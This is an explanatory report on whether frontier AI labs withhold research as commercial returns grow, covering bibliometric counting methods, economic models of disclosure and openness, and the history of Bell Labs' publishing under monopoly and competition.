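# Do AI labs publish less as their commercial returns grow? Evidence from US and Chinese research output

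## How AI research is published and counted

Companies now build nearly all of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford University's yearly statistical survey, attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to companies alone. These companies also do much of the research behind the models, and they can choose whether to publish their methods. The big corporate labs published a great deal through the 2010s. Since about 2023, the frontier labs, meaning the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the time, have withheld much of what goes into their best models. China now publishes more AI papers than the United States. Observers disagree about whether growing commercial returns caused the change at the labs, and about whether China's lead in papers is related to it.

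The disagreement is hard to settle because commercial returns, rivalry and worry about safety all rose together after November 2022, when the US company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Any one of them could make a lab secretive. A lab that earns more from a model loses more when a competitor copies it. A lab with close competitors has reason to hide its methods even if it earns nothing yet, and a lab that fears misuse has reason to hide them even if it has no close competitors. Comparing the years before and after ChatGPT's release cannot separate the effects of these three factors. Cases in which only one factor changed are better evidence, but there are few of them.

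The meaning of "publishing less" depends on what counts as publishing and how publications are counted.

### From open corporate labs to the race after ChatGPT

Google started its Brain research team in 2011 and bought the London company DeepMind in 2014. Facebook, now Meta, opened an AI lab in 2013. These labs recruited university researchers partly by letting them keep publishing. Company labs in China published too, often with universities. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, counted papers that company and university researchers co-wrote for AAAI and IJCAI, two large AI conferences. Microsoft's Beijing lab, Microsoft Research Asia, had the most from 2011 to 2017, and the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba had the most in 2019 and 2021.

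OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit that encouraged its researchers to publish. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all later language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. The first signs that OpenAI was becoming less open came well before ChatGPT. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm, took a billion dollars from Microsoft and held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for some months, citing the risk of misuse. In 2020 it described GPT-3 in a long paper but sold access to the model instead of releasing it.

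ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and Google announced a competitor in February 2023. On 14 March, OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, released Claude. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 did not disclose the model's size or the make-up of its training data. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

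In December 2025, Stanford (2025) reported that seven established AI companies, including Google and Meta, made up more than 35% of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies. It also called OpenAI and Anthropic the most valuable private companies in history. Valuations measure what investors expect a company to earn, so these figures are better evidence of expected returns than of returns already earned.

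### What a lab can release

Open publication, in the strict sense, means releasing a research result together with its method so that outsiders can read, check and build on it. Labs also release a lot of material that does not meet this definition.

AI researchers traditionally publish much of their best work as papers at annual conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, where outside researchers review each submission before the organisers accept it. Reviewers judge the text and seldom rerun the experiments, so how much a reader can check afterwards depends on what comes with the paper. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an attempt by Gundersen and colleagues to repeat a small sample of published AI experiments. The replicators reached the original conclusions for 6 of 7 papers that shared both code and data,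 and for 5 of 15 that shared only data. These samples support only a loose conclusion because they are small and their 95% confidence intervals, about 49% to 97% and about 15% to 58%, overlap. Coakley and colleagues also cite Raff, who rewrote the algorithms of 255 papers from scratch and reproduced 63.4% of them. A careful written description is therefore often enough for a competent stranger to rebuild the method, which makes a paper useful to science but also helps the competitors of a company that publishes it.

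A preprint is a paper posted to a public repository such as arXiv before or instead of formal review. Readers can see the method but not a reviewer's assessment of it. For 2024, Stanford HAI counts about 62,500 AI papers in repositories and about 62,000 at conferences, though some of the repository papers will later appear at a conference or in a journal.

A technical report is a developer's account of its own model, issued without outside review and in as much detail as the developer chooses. Some are as full as a good paper, while others give test scores and leave out nearly everything about how the developer trained the model. Companies don't have to write one. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta issued none for its flagship model Llama 4, and Google was so late with its report on Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers asked about its public commitments.

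Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere publish a yearly index that scores companies out of 100 on this kind of disclosure. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025). The two years are not fully comparable, because the 2025 edition added new questions and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used in training and what happens once a model is in use. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* lists Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI as scoring zero on basic information about the model itself, such as what kinds of input it takes.

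A blog post may report only benchmark scores (results on standard tests) and a few impressive examples, with no method, so an outsider who doubts it can only try the product. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, name OpenAI, Hugging Face and Mistral as important developers that nonetheless publish mostly through their own channels.

Labs can also publish code. Code that runs a finished model shows outsiders how its parts fit together, while training code lets them repeat the work if they have the data and enough computers. Companies rarely release training code. Stanford HAI reports that in 2025 developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without training code and only 4 with open-source training code, whereas the two groups were about equal in 2020. The research institute Epoch AI picks these models by hand for their performance, citations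 or historical importance, so the figures describe prominent models, not all models.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers adjusted during training. They can then run the model on their own machines, measure it, probe its inner workings and train it further. But they cannot read the training data from the weights or retrace how the developer arrived at the model, so the weights reveal rather little of the research. Open weights still reveal more than an API, through which customers send requests to a model on the developer's computers. In 2025, API access was the most common arrangement, covering 45 of the 95 notable models, followed by open weights without restrictions on use.

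The rewards for these forms differ as well. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, argues that university researchers treat code mainly as a means to a paper, since papers bring citations, jobs and grants. For people in companies, code can itself bring standing, and it can make money for their employer. A company could thus stop writing papers but keep releasing software, and to someone who looked only at papers, it would seem to have stopped sharing its work.

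### How papers are counted

The number of AI papers counted depends partly on the database used. Stanford HAI uses OpenAlex, a free and open catalogue of scholarly work, for English-language papers, and a program identifies the AI papers from their titles and abstracts. With this method, Stanford HAI counts about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, including preprints.

Scopus, which the publisher Elsevier owns, is narrower. The National Science Board's *Discovery* (2025), an official US survey of research output, draws on Scopus and covers only articles from peer-reviewed journals and conference proceedings with English titles and abstracts, so it leaves out working papers. The Board's statisticians also exclude journals and proceedings with doubtful standards, which since 2014 has removed between 5% and 9% of articles a year across all sciences. From 2008 to 2023, this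 filter removed about 13% of India's articles and 7% of China's. A preprint that a lab never publishes in a journal or conference proceedings can therefore appear in Stanford's count but not in the Board's, and a blog post will normally appear in neither.

Conference papers are also hard to count, because the big databases were built around journals. Gnewuch and Ruas wanted to cover the ten top AI conferences, but their version of Scopus had no match for three of them. One was NeurIPS, which had more than 26,000 attendees in 2025, the most of any AI conference that Stanford tracks. They replaced each missing conference with the next-ranked one in its subject. Yamauchi and Katsurai gave up on databases because these either lacked AAAI and IJCAI papers or recorded them badly. They downloaded 20,549 papers from the conferences' websites and extracted the authors' employers from the files. They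 sorted most of the institutions with a public register of research organisations and three automatic classifiers, and four people sorted the remaining 1,842 by hand, which took about 35 hours. This method is slow, but it probably gives the most trustworthy counts for this subject.

Studies commonly identify industry papers by affiliation or by funding. Coakley and colleagues count a paper as industry-affiliated if at least one author lists a company as their employer. Gnewuch and Ruas prefer to count papers whose acknowledgements name a company as a funder, because they think money shapes research more directly than a co-author's affiliation does. By their measure, companies funded about 10% of the papers at the conferences they studied between 2018 and 2022. They note that this is lower than affiliation-based estimates, and that the true figure is likely higher because authors sometimes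 leave out their funders.

Funding seems a weaker guide than author affiliation to whether labs publish less. A professor's paper with a Google grant counts as industry-funded even if no Google employee worked on it. A paper that a company's own staff wrote on their normal salaries may list no funding, and a count based on funding would then miss it. Counting by affiliation includes that paper, but it also includes one with a single company intern among twelve university authors.

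**Whole and fractional counting.** When authors of one paper work in different countries or organisations, someone must decide how to divide the credit. Stanford HAI gives the example of a paper with three authors, two at institutions in the United States and one in China. Whole counting gives every country on the paper one full credit, so the United States gets 1 and China gets 1, and a single paper has produced two credits. Fractional counting divides one credit among them, usually by authors: the United States gets 2/3 and China 1/3. In general, if paper $p$ has $a_p$ authors, of whom $a_{c,p}$ work in country $c$, then

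$$W_c = \text{number of papers with } a_{c,p} > 0, \qquad F_c = \sum_p \frac{a_{c,p}}{a_p},$$

where $W_c$ is the whole count and $F_c$ the fractional count. The same arithmetic works for companies and universities.

Whole counting measures how many papers a country took part in, and fractional counting measures how much it contributed, according to the National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators 2018* (2018). Whole counts add up to more than the number of papers. If companies and universities collaborate more, industry's whole count can rise even if company staff do no more research.

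The effect of the counting method varies. *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018* (2020) reports that the bibliometrician Gauffriau looked at 99 studies and found that the choice of method could affect the results in two thirds of them. *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (2015) compared 25 countries under seven methods and found that Iran, Taiwan and Turkey lose at most 12% of their papers when counting changes from whole to fractional. Countries whose researchers write mostly with compatriots share little credit with other countries. NCSES, the US government's centre for science statistics, found that whole and fractional counting gave the same trends for the United States and China across all sciences, with slightly different totals.

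Citation counts are the usual way to measure the importance of research rather than its volume, but they have two drawbacks here. First, *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) explains that whole counting, which gives each country full credit for a paper with authors from several countries, yields higher citation scores because such papers attract more citations on average. Second, citations take time to accumulate, and Gnewuch and Ruas find that AI papers typically collect the most two years after publication. The papers that could show what the labs did after ChatGPT have had only a few years to collect citations, so any ranking of the newest ones will shift.

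Affiliations are sometimes missing from paper records. Stanford HAI could not assign a country to 39.3% of AI papers from 2024, and Jahn (2025), in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, thinks much of the gap is probably due to publishers not passing the data on. Databases also keep adding old papers and correcting records, so NCSES warns readers not to compare figures from different editions of its survey.

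### Shares and counts

AI research has grown so fast that a lab's share of papers can fall while its number of papers rises, so confusing the two can mislead readers even when the data are perfect. Coakley and colleagues counted 1,206 papers at five leading conferences (AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS) in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. The 2014 total covers only four of the conferences because IJCAI did not meet that year, which slightly exaggerates the growth.

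Suppose industry's share of these papers had fallen from 30% to 20% (both percentages are invented) as the total rose from 1,206 to 12,026. Companies would have lost a third of their share but published more than six times as many papers, about 2,405, up from about 362. Their number of papers would have fallen only if their share had dropped below about 3%.

A fall in industry's share of AI papers is poor evidence that labs publish less, because it may only mean that universities, many of them in China, increased their output faster. A rising count can also mislead. If a company triples its research staff but only doubles its papers, each researcher publishes a third less, possibly because of a secrecy policy. A lab could also publish more papers every year while withholding the few results that set its best model apart, and neither its count nor its share would reveal this.

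## The case that commercial returns make labs withhold research

Economists have long found it odd that companies publish research at all. Competitors can use a published result without paying for the work behind it, a benefit economists call a spillover. US businesses spent $337 billion on research and development in 2018, about a fifth of it on research. *The risk of research*, from the American Economic Association, points out that patents usually don't protect this research and that companies often publish it. The economic explanation for what happened at the AI labs is that the benefits of publishing stay roughly the same as a lab's business grows, but the lab loses more by helping competitors because more money is at stake.

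### Why companies publish at all

Researchers like to publish and will accept less money for the chance. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, compared the job offers that individual biologists received and found that employers who let them publish offered lower pay. Employers can therefore offer permission to publish in place of some salary. This has been useful to AI labs, because they recruit heavily from universities. By 2023, about 70% of people with a PhD in AI took jobs in industry, up from 20% two decades earlier (Eastwood, *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*).

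A company with enough money can pay researchers to accept limits on publishing. *The Price of Silence* describes a survey that asked 1,400 junior life scientists how much extra pay they would need to take an industry job that restricted publishing. Their answers varied a great deal, and some would have accepted the restriction for no extra pay. Scientists who saw papers mainly as a way to get their next job wanted less than those who wanted to advance knowledge. The most able and best trained wanted the most, so a lab would have to pay the most extra to the people it most wants to hire. AI researchers may differ from life scientists, but if they are at all similar, a lab whose revenue is growing fast can afford a secrecy policy that a poorer lab could not.

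Companies also do research to understand other people's research. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argued that a firm needs related knowledge before it can recognise and apply a useful outside discovery. They thought this explained why firms pay for basic research even when most of the findings become public. The research gives the firm the background it needs to exploit new science quickly or catch up when a competitor makes a major advance.

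This is a reason to do research, but not necessarily to publish it, since a firm could do the research in secret. According to AcaWiki's summary of his 1990 paper *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, the economist Nathan Rosenberg argued that the best way to stay connected to a research community may be to take part in it. A company that never publishes will find it harder to get early drafts from people who do, or to talk frankly with them.

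A 2015 Google paper is a good example of this exchange. Researchers at Cornell had developed model distillation, a way of getting a smaller and cheaper model to perform about as well as a large one. *I, Google* (Yue, 2023) describes how, nearly a decade later, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at Google extended the idea to neural networks with Google's own speech and image data, then posted the result as a preprint. Google had an obvious commercial interest in models small enough for phones. The preprint had more than 14,000 citations by May 2023.

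Publishing also shows that a company is competent. Nicolas Chapados, who runs research at the business software company ServiceNow, told Hemmadi (2024), in *Publish or profit*, that his group's work helps prove to customers and recruits that the company is serious about AI. Outsiders may improve what a company releases. The Toronto company Cohere worked with thousands of independent researchers to build Aya, a language model covering 101 languages, and released the model and its training data. Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research arm, told Hemmadi that the company's commercial models benefited from what the team learned. She said its paid model Command R+ does particularly well in Arabic, Korean and Simplified Chinese.

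A firm that expects to lose a patent race may also publish its partial results to make the winner's patent harder to get, because an inventor cannot patent something that is already public or an obvious step beyond it. *Publish or Perish*, a law article, describes this strategy. It probably matters less in AI than in fields where patents are strong.

### How companies respond when rivals use their science

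The best evidence that spillovers discourage corporate publishing comes from older industries. *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) covers 800,000 papers by American public companies from 1980 to 2015. The figures below come from the March 2020 manuscript, which covers 3,807 manufacturing firms that did research and held at least one patent.

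The economists used patents to track who was using each company's science, since a patent lists the papers it draws on. When a firm's patent cites the firm's own paper, the research has probably contributed to one of its inventions. When another company's patent cites that paper, the research has spilled over. The economists weighted each outside citation by how closely the two companies' product lines overlapped, so a direct competitor counted for much more than a firm in another business. Most spillovers were fairly harmless. Firms whose papers attracted any patent citations received about 8.6 a year from other companies, but only 3.1 after the weighting.

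They then compared each firm with itself over time, allowing for its research spending and stock of patents, to see whether it published more or fewer papers two years after patent citations to its research changed. Firms published more when their own patents had cited their research and less when competitors' patents had. Investors seemed to agree, since a firm's stock market value relative to its assets rose with citations from its own patents and fell with citations from competitors' patents. This counts against the view that companies publish mainly to build a reputation, because citations from competitors would then be evidence of good work and should raise a firm's value.

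A simple comparison probably understates how much spillovers reduce publishing. When a field becomes promising, a firm and its competitors all do more research and cite each other more, so competitors' citations appear to encourage publishing. To correct for this, Arora and colleagues used research tax credits, which make it cheaper for competitors to invent things without making the field more promising. After the correction, a 10% rise in competitors' citations went with roughly 1.5% fewer papers, about twice the uncorrected figure. At the average firm, one more citation from a competitor reduced output by about 0.2 papers a year, while one more from the firm's own patents increased it by about 0.3.

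Over the 35 years, these companies' papers fell by about 60% relative to their sales. Competitors' patents became about 350% more likely to cite a given corporate paper, and firms' own patents about 150% more likely. Arora and colleagues made a rough calculation that the two citation trends together could account for up to 40% of the fall in publications. They do not claim that their estimates are causal.

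The study is also an imperfect match for AI labs. It covers manufacturers and stops in 2015. Because it counts papers, it cannot distinguish companies that cut their research from those that did as much as before but published less. The economists are mostly concerned with companies that cut research. Xerox, for example, turned its Palo Alto research centre into a separate company in 2002, and DuPont closed its central laboratory in 2016. Frontier labs have instead expanded their research enormously. If the same pressure acts on them, it must affect how much they disclose, which this study did not measure separately.

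In the economists' model, spillovers always make a firm less valuable, but they are certain to reduce its research only if the competing firms' decisions don't affect each other. If a competitor's progress makes a firm want to innovate more, the firm might do more research despite the spillovers.

### A rule for publishing or withholding

The trade-off for a single result fits in one line. A lab that cares only about profit should publish if

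$$B > p \times T \times M,$$

where $B$ is the benefit of publishing, $p$ is the chance that rivals gain from the paper, $T$ is the number of months of lead the lab would lose if they did, and $M$ is the profit that each month of lead brings in.

Suppose, for illustration, that publishing a paper is worth $5 million to a lab in recruitment and reputation, and that there is a 50% chance that rivals will use it to cut the lab's lead by three months. If a month of lead is worth $2 million, the expected loss is 0.5 × 3 × $2 million = $3 million, so the lab publishes. If a month of lead is worth $20 million, the expected loss is $30 million, so the lab withholds the same paper. The lab switches from publishing to withholding when a month of lead becomes worth more than about $3.3 million.

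$M$ differs from revenue. A company might earn billions from customers who would never switch, so a month of lead would be worth little to it. A startup that loses money every month may still have a large $M$ if investors and customers are about to choose between it and a competitor. The rule therefore predicts that secrecy increases with the value of being ahead, which can rise years before profits do. Arora, Belenzon and Dionisi (2023), in *First-mover advantage and the private value of public science*, found something similar for science that anyone can read. Firms gained little on average from using it, especially in crowded technical fields, but the first firm to use it gained more.

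The rule also predicts that labs will be selective. A result that competitors cannot put in a product has a $p$ near zero, so a lab can publish it however rich the lab becomes. ServiceNow seems to behave this way. Chapados said the company is less likely to publish about technology it is currently building into products, and that when it does publish, it replaces its own data with public data. Labs can also reduce the loss by waiting. Google DeepMind has used a publication embargo, which keeps a finished paper private for a set time. By the end of the embargo, competitors may have found the result themselves, so the paper gives away less of the lab's lead and still earns its authors some credit.

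The argument is weakest in assuming that $B$ stays constant. A larger company may gain more from a good scientific reputation, or be better able to spare people to write papers. Richard Socher, chief executive of the AI search company You.com, told Hemmadi that publishing only makes sense for a startup once it is making money. For a company like Socher's, early commercial returns would lead to more papers. The economic case requires $M$ to grow faster than $B$, which is plausible for the largest labs since ChatGPT but not necessarily true.

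### The transformer paper

People in the industry tend to make this argument by citing the transformer, a design that Google described in a published paper and OpenAI used to build its GPT models. Those models led to ChatGPT, which became Google's most serious competitor in years. Aidan Gomez, one of the paper's eight authors, later co-founded Cohere, another competitor.

Google's decision to publish the transformer in 2017 was easy to defend at the time. "Attention Is All You Need" presented it mainly as a better and faster way to translate text, and nobody was selling a general-purpose chatbot, so a month of lead in language models had little obvious value. On this reading, Google applied the rule sensibly and still lost a great deal, because it could not know $M$ when it published. Executives who saw this might reasonably add a margin for the chance that an unremarkable paper turns out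 to be the next transformer, and that margin alone would keep more papers private.

Hemmadi's interviews suggest that ChatGPT changed how companies thought about publishing research. Socher recalled that before its release every major lab published constantly, and said that "OpenAI is kind of the end of some open AI research". Cohere told Hemmadi that it withholds some performance improvements and its proprietary training data for business and safety reasons. These are recollections and explanations from three smaller companies, not the largest labs, so they are better evidence of attitudes in the industry than of any lab's reasons.

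The story also overstates how much publication hurt Google. Google put transformers into its own search engine in 2019 and built on improvements that outsiders published. It had also shown a transformer-based chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021, but had not launched it as a general product when ChatGPT came out. If Google had kept the transformer secret but been just as slow to sell it, it might still have lost its lead, though a few years later.

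Google patented the transformer, but the patent did not stop OpenAI from building on it. Patents protect this kind of invention poorly. An application must explain the method well enough for a specialist to reproduce it, so competitors can learn the method from it. To enforce the patent, the owner must then show that a competitor used the method, which is hard when the competitor trains its models on its own computers and sells only their output. US courts also refuse patents on abstract ideas, including mathematical formulas, and a neural-network design can come close to being one. Even a valid patent may be easy to avoid, because engineers can often get the same effect from a slightly different design.

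Companies still apply for patents. Socher called them "kind of silly" but had applied for one on the use of language models in search, because patents can deter lawsuits and bring in licence fees. ServiceNow sometimes files for protection before it publishes. Arora and colleagues note that corporate research declined least in the life sciences, where patents are strongest, and more in fields such as chemicals and information technology. This pattern fits the idea that weak patents encourage secrecy, but they offer the link as speculation, and other differences between the industries could explain it.

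### Economic models of openness

In recent economic models, AI companies choose how open to be based on profit. In Qiu, Laufer and colleagues' *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025), a developer picks a level of openness from 0 (no release) to 1 (everything public). A second company then adapts the model for a particular use, and the two share the revenue. The developer collects fees if it keeps its model nearly closed, but gains only reputation if it opens the model fully.

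The two extremes are enough to show how the model works. Let $\alpha_0$ be the model's performance at the start, $\delta$ the developer's share of revenue when closed, $\varepsilon$ its gain in reputation per unit of final performance when open, and $c$ the cost of running the model. Without regulation, the formulas of Qiu and colleagues give the developer approximately

$$\text{closed: } (\delta - c)\,\alpha_0 \qquad\qquad \text{open: } \varepsilon\left(\alpha_0 + \frac{1-c}{2}\right) - \alpha_0 .$$

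The fraction in the second expression is the other company's improvement when it has full access, and the final $\alpha_0$ is the cost of documenting the model and releasing it safely. Suppose $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.5 and $c$ is 0.1, which are again invented numbers. A weak model with $\alpha_0 = 0.1$ earns its developer 0.04 if closed and about 0.18 if open. A strong one with $\alpha_0 = 1$ earns 0.4 if closed and loses about 0.28 if open. The developer of the weak model needs outside help to make it worth much, while the developer of the strong one can simply charge for it.

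In the full model, the companies bargain over $\delta$ and the developer can choose any level between open and closed. The better the AI model, the more its developer still prefers to keep it closed, even when openness brings a good reputation. Qiu and colleagues compare this result with actual releases, noting that closed models have stayed several months ahead of open-weight ones and that Google has released weaker open models alongside stronger closed ones.

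Much of the result comes from the assumptions, though. The cost of opening a model rises one for one with its performance, and $\varepsilon$ can never exceed 1, so the reputation from a strong model cannot cover the cost of releasing it unless other companies improve it a lot. The theoretical model also has no competing developer, so it explains secrecy by lost fees alone and leaves out the risk that a rival copies the method.

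In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model competition between an established developer and a newcomer. The established developer sets a fee and a level of openness, and a customer builds a product on its model. In a second period, the newcomer offers an alternative. Openness makes the first model easier to build on, but it also helps the customer switch to the newcomer later. The customer's experience with the first model discourages switching, because part of it would be wasted.

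Openness here falls and then rises as customers become easier to keep, so more valuable customers do not always mean more secrecy. When experience with the model matters little, the developer expects to lose the customer whatever it does, so it opens up completely and charges a high fee while it can. When experience matters more, the customer is worth keeping, and the developer restricts openness to make leaving harder. When experience matters a great deal, the developer cuts its fee, lets the customer become attached and can be more open again. In the publishing rule, $M$ therefore depends on whether disclosure would actually make the lab lose customers, and a lab with very loyal customers has less reason to withhold research.

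Neither model is directly about papers, because both concern access to a finished system, which a lab can open or close separately from its methods. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) comes closer because it models the disclosure of information. A lab that finds evidence its model is dangerous can warn the public, but the warning also gives some indication of how advanced the lab is, and a competitor may speed up in response. The lab issues the warning if the benefit, minus the cost of preparing it, exceeds the probability that the competitor speeds up multiplied by the resulting loss. This is the publishing rule with $T \times M$ combined into a single quantity.

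Ding assumes that a lab with a valuable lead loses more when a competitor accelerates, so such labs stay silent more often. The competitor knows that the most advanced labs tend to keep quiet, so it infers less progress from any warning that does appear, and it often responds only some of the time. The probability of a response, $p$, falls as more leaders go silent, which limits how much a lab loses by speaking. The argument also depends on the competitor still being able to catch up. If the lead were too large to overcome, news of it would discourage the competitor, and the leading lab would have reason to advertise it.

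### Secrets that leave with staff

One objection is that AI labs cannot keep secrets for long. Researchers change employers often, and the field is small enough that people at competing labs know one another. All eight of Google's transformer authors had left the company by 2023, and they would have taken their knowledge with them even if they had not published. If competitors will learn a result anyway, a lab that withholds it gives up all of $B$ and gains very little.

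Because secrets leak, $T$ in the rule should count only the months of lead that secrecy actually preserves. With the invented numbers from before and a month of lead worth $20 million, secrecy pays if it keeps the result from competitors for more than half a month. At $2 million, it has to last more than five months. Leaks are therefore a good argument for openness when a lead is worth little, but a much weaker one when it is very valuable, because even a leaky secret may last a few weeks.

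Researchers who change jobs also spread knowledge more slowly than papers do. A paper reaches every competitor on the same day, whereas a researcher joins one company, and trade-secret law forbids them to bring documents or code. They do bring their judgement and their memory of what failed, which papers usually leave out. Sometimes a competitor needs only a rumour that something can be done to decide where to spend its computing power, and no publication policy can prevent that kind of leak. Ding cites OpenAI's report that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing that someone outside had made a breakthrough.

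Hooker offered some evidence that secrecy works despite the leaks. Language models date from when the big labs still published, and by 2024 the open ones were fairly close to the proprietary ones. Models that also handle images and sound arrived after the labs had begun to share less, and among these the proprietary ones were well ahead. This is one executive's comparison, and the newer models might have been harder to copy for other reasons, such as the cost of collecting the data. But the gap is what one would expect if withholding a method gives a lab a useful head start.

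A secrecy policy might even cause some of the leaks. The survey of life scientists found that the most able wanted the most money to give up publishing, so a lab that doesn't pay them enough may lose them, and what they know, to a competitor. The losses from these extra departures count toward $B$, the benefit a lab gives up by not publishing. A company that can raise pay as fast as its secrets gain value can manage this expense, but a smaller lab with the same secrets and less cash may have a good reason to keep publishing.

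## The case that monopoly profits pay for open research and rivalry ends it

The same economics supports a nearly opposite explanation of the labs' secrecy. A lab withholds a result when publishing it would help competitors too much, so a company with no close competitor has little reason to withhold anything. If its profits are also secure, it can pay for research that may be useless for decades. On this view, corporate labs published freely while a dominant business funded them, and stopped doing so when they had to compete. Commercial returns would then support open research as long as competitors didn't threaten those returns.

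People who hold this view usually point to Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T.

### How telephone bills paid for science

AT&T and its subsidiaries, known as the Bell System, ran most of the US telephone network until 1984. Researchers at AT&T's Bell Labs, which opened in 1925, invented the transistor and the solar cell, and one of them, Claude Shannon, worked out information theory, the mathematics of sending messages reliably. According to the Wall Street Journal's *What Legendary RD Organization Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation* (2026), the Labs had about 25,000 staff and an annual budget of $2 billion by the early 1980s. Most of the staff developed equipment, and MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead, Long Live Bell Labs* puts the number doing research at only about 1,300 of roughly 24,000. For decades after the Second World War, these researchers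 tried to be first or best in their fields, and publishing papers was part of that.

Telephone customers paid for the research. The National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006) describes a levy on the revenue of most of the Bell companies, which state regulators approved. The levy cost AT&T's shareholders very little because of how regulators set telephone prices. Under rate-of-return regulation, a company may collect revenue of

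$$R = E + rK,$$

where $E$ is its operating expenses, $K$ is the capital it has invested and $r$ is the return that the regulator permits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that expenses are $900 million, capital is $1 billion and the permitted return is 6%. The company may collect $960 million, which leaves $60 million for shareholders. If it spends another $10 million on research and the regulator accepts this as an expense, it may collect $970 million and shareholders still get $60 million. A company in a competitive market that spent the extra $10 million could not simply raise its prices, so its profit would fall until the research paid off.

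Bell also risked little by publishing. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, report that in 1956 AT&T owned or controlled 98% of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of the local ones. Its local companies bought all their equipment from Western Electric, another Bell subsidiary, and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A competitor that used Bell Labs' published research to build a telephone would have had almost nobody to sell it to. In the publish-or-withhold rule, the chance that rivals gain from a paper was therefore close to zero.

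Patents also protected Bell. It applied for patents on the transistor in June 1948, before announcing the invention on 1 July. AI labs cannot rely on patents in the same way.

### What the law made Bell share

One reply is that antitrust law left Bell little choice but to share its discoveries. In January 1949 the US government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T, accusing them of monopolising telephone equipment, partly by refusing to license patents. Bell's managers did not want to draw attention to their market power by charging a lot for the transistor, so they offered it to other companies on standard terms. In April 1952 more than 100 people from 40 companies attended a nine-day symposium on the technology and toured a transistor factory. Afterwards 30 companies bought licences, each paying a $25,000 advance on royalties.

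The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. Bell had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge and its later ones for a reasonable fee. It also had to stay out of every industry except telecommunications. The licensing duty still applied a generation later. *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (Biunno, 1981), a federal judge's ruling on what the decree allowed, mentions an applicant that had asked the court to set the royalties for Bell's modem patents.

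To measure the effect of the free licences, Watzinger and colleagues matched Bell's patents with others from the same year and technical field that had received as many citations before 1949. From 1955 to 1960, other companies' patents cited Bell's about 17% more often than expected from the matched patents. The increase was 32% among young and small companies and individual inventors, and about 6% among everyone else. Four companies, including General Electric and Westinghouse, already had access to Bell's patents under earlier agreements, and their citations of those patents did not increase. The licences therefore probably caused the rise.

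Nearly all the gain came from outside telecommunications. Bell still controlled the customers in its own industry, so free use of its patents helped competitors there very little. This is strong evidence that a well-protected monopolist can give away knowledge without losing its market. Bell had no market to protect outside telecommunications. About 58% of the licensed patents belonged mainly to industries in which Bell did not compete, and after 1956 it could not enter them.

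The study is about permission to use inventions, though. Patents are public, so companies could read Bell's patented methods before 1956, but they needed a licence to use them. The decree did not require Bell to write papers. Shannon published information theory and Bell announced the transistor in 1948, before the government sued. The antitrust case therefore explains the cheap licences better than it explains the papers.

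Vincent Larivière, an information scientist at the University of Montreal, makes a broader claim in Times Higher Education's *Tech giants lagging on publishing record* (2018). He says AT&T "had no choice but to invest" part of its profits in research as a condition of its monopoly. In the National Research Council's account, the levy sounds more like permission than a duty. Either way, Bell's arrangement with its regulators gave it a source of research money that AI labs lack. Those labs set their own prices, must find their own research money and have no comparable duty to license their methods to competitors. A company with Bell's profits but without its regulators might have shared less of its research.

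### What happened when competition arrived

A second antitrust suit broke up the Bell System on 1 January 1984. The local telephone companies became independent and stopped paying for Bell Labs, and AT&T had to compete for long-distance customers. If rivalry ends open research, open research at Bell Labs should have declined after the breakup.

The National Research Council thinks the breakup began the decline of long-term research at Bell Labs, but the research staff didn't shrink for a long time. The Bell System had about 1,200 researchers in 1981, and its successor companies together had 1,920 in 1997 and 1,570 by 2001. Competition seems to have changed what the researchers worked on well before it reduced their number.

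Papers eventually became scarcer too. Larivière, Macaluso and colleagues (2018), in *Vanishing industries and the rising monopoly of universities in published research*, found that Bell Labs had about five papers for every patent through most of the 1980s. By 2014, under different owners, it had about five patents for every paper. The breakup may not explain all of this change over thirty years, because the collapse of telecommunications shares after 2000 would have hurt research budgets even if the Bell System had survived.

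The monopoly had also held back other people's research. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, compared telecommunications with similar technologies in which Bell had not been active. After the breakup, patenting by US inventors in telecommunications rose by 19% relative to the other technologies. Bell's successors patented about 24% less than expected but made as many top inventions as before. The study counts patents, so it doesn't measure whether the companies published less, but it shows that an industry can have a famous open laboratory and still invent less than it could.

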